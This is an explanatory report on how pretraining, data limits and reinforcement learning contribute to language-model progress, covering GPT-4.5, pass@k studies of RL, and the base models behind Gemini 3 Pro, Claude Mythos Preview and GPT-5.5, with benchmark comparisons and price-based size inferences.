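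The cause was overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't occur elsewhere. The standard defence is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2. With that change, larger models always did better, and the loss levelled off at 3.43. Training several models separately and combining their predictions lowered the loss further. With unlimited numbers of ever larger models, it would approach 3.17.

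To express this as an amount of text, the team fitted L = A/D^α + E to each approach, using 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The exponents (α) were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the loss that would remain with unlimited text (E) was between 1.89 and 1.96. Using the middle of each range, the loss at 200 million tokens is 1.825 above the minimum for the usual approach and 1.245 above it for the best approach. The ratio is 1.47, so the usual approach would need about 1.47^(1/0.235), or roughly five, times as much text to do as well. Kim and colleagues' own figure is 5.17.

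Part of that gain depends on extrapolating curves to infinity, but five 1.4-billion-parameter models that the team trained already matched the effect of training on 3.75 times as much text. A new 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by eight models kept 83% of their advantage. It is much less certain that the method works at the frontier, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20,000 times as much text as the largest of these experiments.

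### Is data already holding progress back?

Published training runs don't yet suggest that public text as a whole has run out. Villalobos and colleagues' trend would have put the largest training sets at nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. V4-Pro used 33 trillion, about 8% of the usable stock they estimated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be much closer to the limit, but they don't publish their totals.

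Good mathematical text is far scarcer. DeepSeek's search found 120 billion tokens, only about 0.1% of Common Crawl by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of its size. Meta devoted about a quarter of Llama 3's training tokens, or 3.9 trillion, to mathematics and reasoning. That would be more than 30 passes through DeepSeek's collection, well beyond the point where repetition stops helping, so Meta must have counted a much wider range of text, repeated some of it or generated more. Records of long programming or research tasks are probably rarer still because people seldom write down every step, which helps explain why developers have recently generated so many of them. These shortages have changed what laboratories train on, but there is no public evidence that they have slowed the progress of the best models.

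## GPT-4.5 and the division of work between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Late in 2024, many people in the AI industry came to believe that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, seemed to confirm this, because a smaller model with more reinforcement learning (RL) scored much higher in contest mathematics. Whether that result counts against pretraining depends partly on whether RL gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already had.

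### The reports of late 2024

Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its series, had slipped. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, codenamed Orion, was better than GPT-4, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from December 2024, summarises both reports and adds circumstantial evidence that for about a year, the leading companies had released small and medium-sized models that matched their older large ones, but no new large models that were dramatically better.

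SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, disputed the reports. It said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model performed as well as its scale predicted, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Prices suggest a motive, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Understanding AI replied that customers would have paid a high price for a dramatically better model, so disappointing performance was probably part of the reason. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's claim about scaling, because a model can perform as well as its scale predicts and still not be worth five times the price to customers.

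### GPT-4.5 and its scores

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest chat model and credits more compute, more data, and new methods in architecture and optimisation. It doesn't give the model's size or training compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed the model at the "next order of magnitude" after GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. No single OpenAI cluster had enough chips for the run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, saying that OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters. According to the notes, developers paid 15 times as much per input token and 10 times as much per output token as they did for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

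OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Reasoning models start from a pretrained model and learn through reinforcement learning to write out logical steps before answering (Fortune, 2025).

| Score (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
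| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

On AIME, GPT-4.5 scored about four times as high as GPT-4o without long reasoning, and its knowledge ended in October 2023, before the contest. o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 on AIME, but GPT-4.5 was far ahead of o3-mini on factual recall and the freelance jobs. DeepSeek-V4 later showed a similar pattern. Its larger model was well ahead on factual recall, while RL and long reasoning mattered most on contest problems.

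The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone. OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5's results on these tests "purely" to larger-scale pretraining, but the same announcement describes advances in post-training, including new ways to train large models on data from smaller ones.

Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong precedent. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold between whole-numbered generations. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute, which is half that step on the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use. Chen told The Decoder that GPT-4.5 performed as the company had projected from its earlier models. He is not a neutral source, but outsiders reached a similar conclusion. The newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of Meta's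 eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was on that trend or slightly above it. This is a lenient test, because the Llama models came out within eight months of one another, while OpenAI had two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to improve its methods, which should have put GPT-4.5 clearly above the trend. OpenAI has since published the model's measured loss, which is more direct evidence.

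Rival companies were getting better results from smaller models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 in many areas despite being significantly smaller. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an earlier Sonnet model. Larger pretraining runs still improved models in 2025, but other ways of improving them were much cheaper.

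### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The exact figures are uncertain, and the estimate covers only the final training run. Total development compute probably rose, since OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024.

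Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New RL methods for reasoning then made tripling the post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling pretraining adds $400 million while tripling post-training adds $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, or $20 million in this example. That ratio comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. It probably doesn't hold for factual recall, where o3-mini did much worse than either of the larger models.

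OpenAI could instead have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks to do so. Post-training methods need many trials, and each trial takes longer with a large model because RL requires the model to generate its own attempts. Anthropic was ahead in coding, which put pressure on OpenAI to release something soon. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run for customers, although OpenAI could have achieved the same saving by training a small model to imitate a large one.

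Chips were also in short supply. Another hundredfold step would have required about 10^27 operations, which Josh You estimates in Transformer would take at least 200,000 GPUs. At the rate Meta's chips ran when training Llama 3, 200,000 of them would need about 145 days, and finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. By one estimate, 44% of its compute went to serving users, which would leave the equivalent of 280,000 chips for all research and training.

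These constraints were temporary, and so was the chance to scale up RL with relatively little compute. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and tripling either would then take the same amount of compute. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to rise again with OpenAI's next flagship model, and the leading laboratories did later return to new base models.

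*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) makes the stronger claim that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If true, this would be the best available evidence of how much RL can do at a frontier laboratory. But Kourabi and Patel give no source, and they also say that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training projects back into mid-training, which is next-token prediction. Even on their account, then, some of the progress may have come from mid-training rather than from RL and fine-tuning.

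### Measuring ability with repeated attempts

A higher score after RL could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts (pass@1 is ordinary accuracy).

Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt. After RL, the model solves 70% of the problems with a 60% chance per attempt and never solves the rest. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.95^k, and the RL model's is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4^k):

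| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

In this invented example, RL has made the model eight times as accurate on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve some problems it used to solve occasionally. If RL had taught it to solve new problems, it should have kept its advantage when allowed many attempts (large k).

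Running exactly k attempts would give a noisy result. Researchers usually generate a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n would include at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

A high pass@k has limited practical use unless something can pick out the correct attempt. Software tests can do this for code, but a user with 64 different proofs may have no way to tell which is right. Raising pass@1 is therefore useful even if RL adds no new abilities.

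### When base models overtake RL-trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics. The RL models did better when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding and for problems with images, though the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

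The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model itself and tested it along the way on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and on 500 problems from MATH:

| RL steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

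After 150 steps, the base model led by less than a point on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts, and the RL model was ahead on MATH. Three of the six RL algorithms tested produced models that scored slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH. Only with more training did it become clear that the RL model could solve a narrower range of problems. These results strongly suggest that RL added little in this setup when the model had many attempts, but they are weaker evidence that RL always narrows what a model can do.

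On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a selection of coding problems, the model before RL training solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the earlier model had not solved.

A model can also reach a correct final answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. This kind of checking is difficult. One of the two AIME solutions that the team prints as examples of correct reasoning contains two errors that cancel out. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and so reaches the right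 answer, 73.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 scored well above its base model at every k. R1's solutions gave it methods it didn't already know, whereas in RL a model learns only from its own attempts and gets no reward on a problem it never solves.

These models were small by frontier standards, and the team's own RL runs lasted only a few hundred steps, mostly on standard mathematics problems. Frontier laboratories use far more RL compute, and their models learn from long tasks that involve using tools, where each step brings new information. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the RL methods of the time and suggest that longer training and tasks with many steps could overcome the limit.

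### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, tested prolonged RL and reached the opposite conclusion. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites it as evidence that RL can produce large improvements on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do poorly. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the same argument, that RL can find new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar and training lasts long enough. Longer training can't be enough by itself, since it lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The choice of tasks probably matters more. But synthetic puzzles are where pretraining is least likely to have helped, so ProRL's result may not carry over to ordinary mathematics and code, which make up much of a frontier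 model's training text.

Neither side knew exactly what its base models had learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues solved this by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo. They could set the number of arithmetic operations each problem required, and they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran RL on problems of different difficulty:

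- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever problems it used.
- On harder problems, RL raised pass@128, by as much as 42 points, if it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base model could solve these occasionally.
- Training only on much easier or much harder problems worked less well. The easy ones left little to learn, and the hard ones produced too few correct attempts to reward.

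This explains much of the conflict, and both results can be correct. Yue and colleagues tested abilities that pretraining had already covered well, while ProRL tested tasks beyond those abilities.

RL also needed pretraining to include some examples from the new setting. In another experiment, the team varied how often pretraining included simple two-operation problems in a second setting, with different objects and names. RL couldn't transfer the model's skills to that setting when these problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

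The team then compared ways to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. Mid-training with a little RL worked best for problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems needed mostly RL after some mid-training. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

The experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than any study of existing models can, but only for one narrow kind of arithmetic. It can't show how many of the problems that matter for frontier models are only slightly too hard for a base model. A frontier model's training text is so broad that even its developers may not know which problems are new to it.

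### Studies from 2026

Several later studies support the view that RL mostly elicits existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. However, these are easy school problems and the RL was short. The study concludes that longer RL can add modest improvements in reasoning.

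*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may come from models learning to finish within the test's token limit, since a base model that rambles may run out of tokens before it answers. The study therefore counts a solved problem as evidence of new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare, even though the test overcounts them. A base model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, and the test would then wrongly count the problem as new.

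*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position. It intervenes on the base model of one RL-trained model and traces the improvement on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make. A model may have nearly all the skills for a solution and still go wrong at one or two points. Whether correcting those points counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

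Other experiments found that RL slightly extended the range of problems a model could solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models that use tools. With 64 attempts at each problem in one category, the RL model solved 81% and the base model 77%. The RL model solved five problems that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. A model fine-tuned on examples solved 73%. On pure mathematics, which the RL training didn't cover, the RL and base models solved the same number of problems.

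*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL to unfinished base models. On GSM8K, RL after fine-tuning on worked examples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the same base model raised both. Fine-tuning before RL may therefore cause some of the narrowing that other studies attribute to RL. It can't cause all of it, since Yue and colleagues also found narrowing in mathematics models that went straight from pretraining to RL.

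### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the two stages combine. They used chess because it is cheap enough to repeat the whole process many times and because a program can check every move. Their models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human games. They then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally practised on puzzles through RL. The team compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted this law to the results:

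R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N and T are the model's parameters and pretraining tokens, C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of compute. The first term means that a model with lower pretraining loss scores higher after the same amount of RL. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which was larger for models trained on more tokens.

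Suppose one model gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute and another, with more pretraining, gains 7. After two such increases, the first has gained 8 points and the second 14. The extra 6 points required both the additional pretraining and the RL, so they cannot be attributed to either stage alone.

The best division of compute also changed with the budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting RL early on a weak base model wasted compute, but once the base model was good enough, more RL helped more than further pretraining. These results were for single attempts at each puzzle. With 16 attempts, RL hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining often helped more.

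Shen and colleagues also examined which moves RL made more likely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones. This helps explain why pass@1 can improve a lot while pass@16 hardly changes.

A chess puzzle has one best move at each step, which makes it an easier test than most research or programming. The team therefore repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. But all of those versions came from one pretraining run, and most of the chess RL runs stopped well before their scores levelled off. The law also can't hold near the maximum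 score, where a stronger model has less room to improve. The law is the best public evidence that pretraining makes RL more productive, but applying it to a frontier model would mean extrapolating to a far larger scale.

### Dividing the credit

If the two stages strengthen each other, there may be no single answer to how much of a gain came from pretraining. Suppose that a better base model doubles a score and RL triples it:

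| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 10% | 30% |
| New base model | 20% | 60% |

The total gain is 50 points. If the laboratory improves the base model first, pretraining appears to add 10 points and RL 40. If it adds RL first, RL appears to add 20 points and pretraining 30, raising the score from 30 to 60. Pretraining's share of the gain is therefore 20% or 60%, depending only on which is counted first.

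OpenAI has not published results for GPT-4.5 with the kind of RL that produced o3-mini, so comparing GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini leaves such a table incomplete. The DeepSeek-V4 results come closer to filling it. On Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, long reasoning added 32 points to the smaller model's score and 38 to the larger one's. On command-line tasks, it added 8 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. The slightly bigger gains for the larger model are consistent with pretraining and RL strengthening each other, but the modes being compared had both gone through post-training, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

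The experiments also make it unlikely that RL can replace pretraining indefinitely. If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model sets the limit. But even if RL can extend those abilities from problems the model occasionally solves, better pretraining lets it start from harder problems. Chen made a similar point about GPT-4.5, telling The Decoder that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason with it. On this view, GPT-4.5's scores without heavy RL were a poor guide to the value of its pretraining, and the better test is how much RL can improve a new, stronger base model.

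## The new base models behind Gemini 3, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Google announced Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. Each reportedly combined a new base model with heavy reinforcement learning. The launch documents don't give the models' size, training compute or scores before post-training, so outsiders have had to judge the pretraining from brief staff statements, press reports, and clues such as price and knowledge cutoff (the date of the latest training text).

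### Gemini 3 Pro

Of the three companies, Google was the clearest about whether its model had a new base. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which implies that Google pretrained it from scratch. Google DeepMind attributes part of the mixture-of-experts model's improvement over earlier Gemini models to changes in architecture. Google also trained it with RL on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, so the improvement didn't come from pretraining alone.

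In a post on X, Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, credited both pretraining and post-training for the gain from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0. He called the gain "as big as we've ever seen" and attributed a "drastic jump" to pretraining, but gave no loss figure or comparison of base models to support this.

Outsiders disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro is larger than its predecessor. In a Bluesky thread, Kellogg (2025) concluded that it is much larger, because it recalled an unusually large number of facts and, among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tend to recall more. Tunguz, in *Gemini 3 Proves Pretraining Scaling Laws Intact*, claims that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 both have one trillion parameters, but doesn't give a source. Kellogg's inference has a better basis, and it fits the DeepSeek models, where V4-Pro recalled far more facts than the smaller V4-Flash.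 But V4-Flash recalled slightly more than V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters, so better or more training text can also improve recall.

Part of Gemini 3's improvement on exam questions may have come from spending on RL. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) report that Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 for science and mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. They think this explains the model's large gain on that exam.

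### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the pretraining data only in general terms. The company used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the data, and did substantial post-training after pretraining. Anthropic doesn't specify in the card whether the base model was new or whether it was larger or smaller than the one behind Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

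Anthropic says the gains it can identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. It interviewed the people involved to confirm this, but it keeps the details secret because they would help competitors. The advances could be in pretraining, RL or both.

The claim that Mythos is larger comes mostly from the press. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* places Mythos in a new class of larger models. Kan and colleagues say Anthropic's newest pretrained model is codenamed "Capybara", and LLM Reference, a third-party database, identifies Capybara as Mythos Preview.

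The same database gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, and Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026. If both dates are right, Anthropic had less than three months to train on the newest text and do at least some post-training. Meta's largest Llama 3 run would have taken 67 days without interruptions. Anthropic probably began pretraining earlier and added the newest text towards the end. A recent cutoff is weak evidence of a new base model, because a developer can also train an old one further on newer text.

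### GPT-5.5

The evidence for a new base model behind GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model codenamed Spud to Big Technology as "a new pre-train" shortly before the release. Kan and colleagues identify GPT-5.5 as the first public model built on Spud and describe Spud as OpenAI's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) doesn't mention pretraining.

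Kan and colleagues also dispute a common reading of statements by OpenAI and Nvidia that the model was "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They write that only the RL took place there and that pretraining never reached that scale, but they don't say how they know. If they are right, OpenAI enlarged the base model and the RL run at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

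### How much the scores improved

Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a range of benchmarks. It also improved on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, especially on two that resemble a pretraining team's work: running a scaling-law experiment and speeding up a training program.

Anthropic and OpenAI published these scores for their new models and the previous ones:

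| Test (%) | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 53.4 | 77.8 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics: USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 42.3 | 97.6 | 95.2 | – |
| Mathematics: FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level problems) | – | – | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| Science: LAB-Bench FigQA (figures from biology papers) | 58.5 | 79.7 | – | – |
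| Science: GeneBench (analysis of genetic data) | – | – | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.0 | 56.8 | 39.8 | 41.4 |

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview at maximum reasoning effort and averaged its scores over repeated attempts. OpenAI used its "xhigh" effort setting for both GPT models. The scores for USAMO, FigQA and Humanity's Last Exam were obtained without tools.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Mythos Preview scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 scored less than one point higher than GPT-5.4. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.5 solved about four more of the roughly 50 problems than GPT-5.4 did. It improved most on long inputs. In a test of retrieving particular passages from texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, its score rose from 36.6% to 74.0%.

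Some of Mythos Preview's improvement on the USAMO was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, although the result looks like the strongest evidence that the model was a breakthrough. Anthropic's earlier model was unusually weak at proofs, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the same contest. According to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-5.4 before it had scaled up pretraining again. Mythos Preview couldn't have memorised the solutions, because the contest took place after its training data ended.

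New pretraining data can also raise scores through contamination, because a more recent copy of the web may contain more leaked answers. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts that a model is supposed to look up online. Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly without tools or extended reasoning, but in some cases it wrote a long response and worked out the answer from what it knew. The figure was 15.1% when counting only short responses, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. For SWE-Bench Pro and two related tests, Anthropic used a model to look for solutions that seemed copied. Removing the flagged problems reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points at Anthropic's standard threshold, so memorisation probably explains little of the 24-point gain.

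Changes in test conditions can affect a benchmark score as much as a new model does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI reports 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran its own test of GPT-5.4 and got 68.3%. When it allowed more time and corrected some faulty tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose to 75.3% and Mythos Preview's rose from 82% to 92.1%.

### Inferring size from price

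GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125, about five times as much as Opus. If price were proportional to arithmetic per token, GPT-5.5 would have twice as many active parameters as GPT-5.4, and Mythos Preview about five times as many as Opus.

OpenAI's other prices contradict that reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version for harder questions, costs $30 and $180, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro. By the same reasoning, that would mean the model hasn't grown. OpenAI also charges different prices for GPT-5.5 itself, with half the standard rate for customers who can wait for their answers and 2.5 times the standard rate for those who want priority. At the half rate, it costs as much as GPT-5.4 did at the standard one.

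A developer can also charge more per token if its model needs fewer tokens. Kan and colleagues argue that customers care about the cost of a completed task. In its best BrowseComp result, Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task, compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6. If all of these were output tokens, a task would cost:

- Mythos Preview: 0.226 million × $125 = $28.25
- Opus 4.6: 1.11 million × $25 = $27.75

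Real tasks include many input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. But Mythos Preview's input and output prices are both five times Opus's, so the costs would still be close if the mix of input and output were similar. Anthropic could have based Mythos Preview's price on what the work was worth to customers, regardless of the model's size.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Opus 4.7, and the new one splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens. Kan and colleagues regard this as a hidden price increase of up to 35%.

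Scarcity can push prices up too. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, according to Big Technology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the November 2026 model, 68% less than for the preview. The new model may be smaller, or Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run a large one, accepted a lower profit or obtained more chips. The price alone doesn't show which of these happened.

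Speed isn't a reliable guide to a model's size either. OpenAI says that larger models are often slower but that GPT-5.5 generates tokens as fast as GPT-5.4. It designed the model together with the newer Nvidia systems that run it, and distributing work better across each chip increased speed by more than 20%. A larger model could therefore run as fast as its smaller predecessor. Size is even harder to infer from speed in mixture-of-experts models, because parameters not used for a given token still take up memory but add little arithmetic.

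Mythos Preview was probably larger than Opus 4.6. The fivefold price difference would be hard to explain if the two models cost the same to run, and press reports describe a larger model. GPT-5.5 was probably larger than GPT-5.4, and the main evidence is what Kan and colleagues report. No public evidence shows how much larger either model was.

### Did pretraining cause the gains?

A laboratory could answer this by giving its old and new base models the same post-training and testing both with the same tools and reasoning effort. None of the three companies has published such a comparison, and between one model and the next they changed several other things:

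- **Reinforcement learning.** Google bought new questions, and OpenAI reportedly used a cluster of 100,000 chips.
- **Tools and test software.** With tools, Mythos Preview scored 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, eight points more than without them.
- **Reasoning effort.** Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Its Deep Think mode scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

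Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the best evidence that large gains don't require a new base model. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, it is based on Gemini 3 Pro, yet it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning more than knowledge, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work. Google may also use "based on" broadly. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) applies the phrase to the whole family, including Flash and Flash-Lite, which are presumably smaller and so can't simply be Gemini 3 Pro with further training. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had more next-token training too.

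Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that RL works better on a stronger base model, so Gemini 3 Pro's new base model may still have made the later gain possible. Google hasn't published a test of the same post-training on Gemini 2.5, so there is no way to check.

People also disagree about whether the gains were unusual. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry's claims, has pointed out that Mythos Preview lay close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. But Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which relies mostly on internal tests. Using that index, it found that its models' scores had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the recent period.

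Both can be right, because Anthropic measured the trend only in its own models. Suppose the industry's best model scores 150, then 155, then 160, while Anthropic's best scores 148, then 150, then 160. Anthropic's latest gain is five times its previous one, but its new model is on the industry's trend. The USAMO scores fit this pattern, but Mythos Preview led GPT-5.4 by 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic also cautions that few of its tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different set of tests could change the result.

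Marcus's point counts against the idea that larger base models suddenly accelerated the whole field. But pretraining may still have mattered, because laboratories have kept the trend going by improving pretraining, RL and much else, and progress might have fallen below the trend without the new base models. A faster rise at Anthropic isn't evidence for pretraining in particular, since the company hasn't disclosed which research advances produced it.

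### The models of late 2026

For months after these releases, Google kept building on the same base. Its July 2026 summary lists Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models based on Gemini 3 Pro and still gives January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff.

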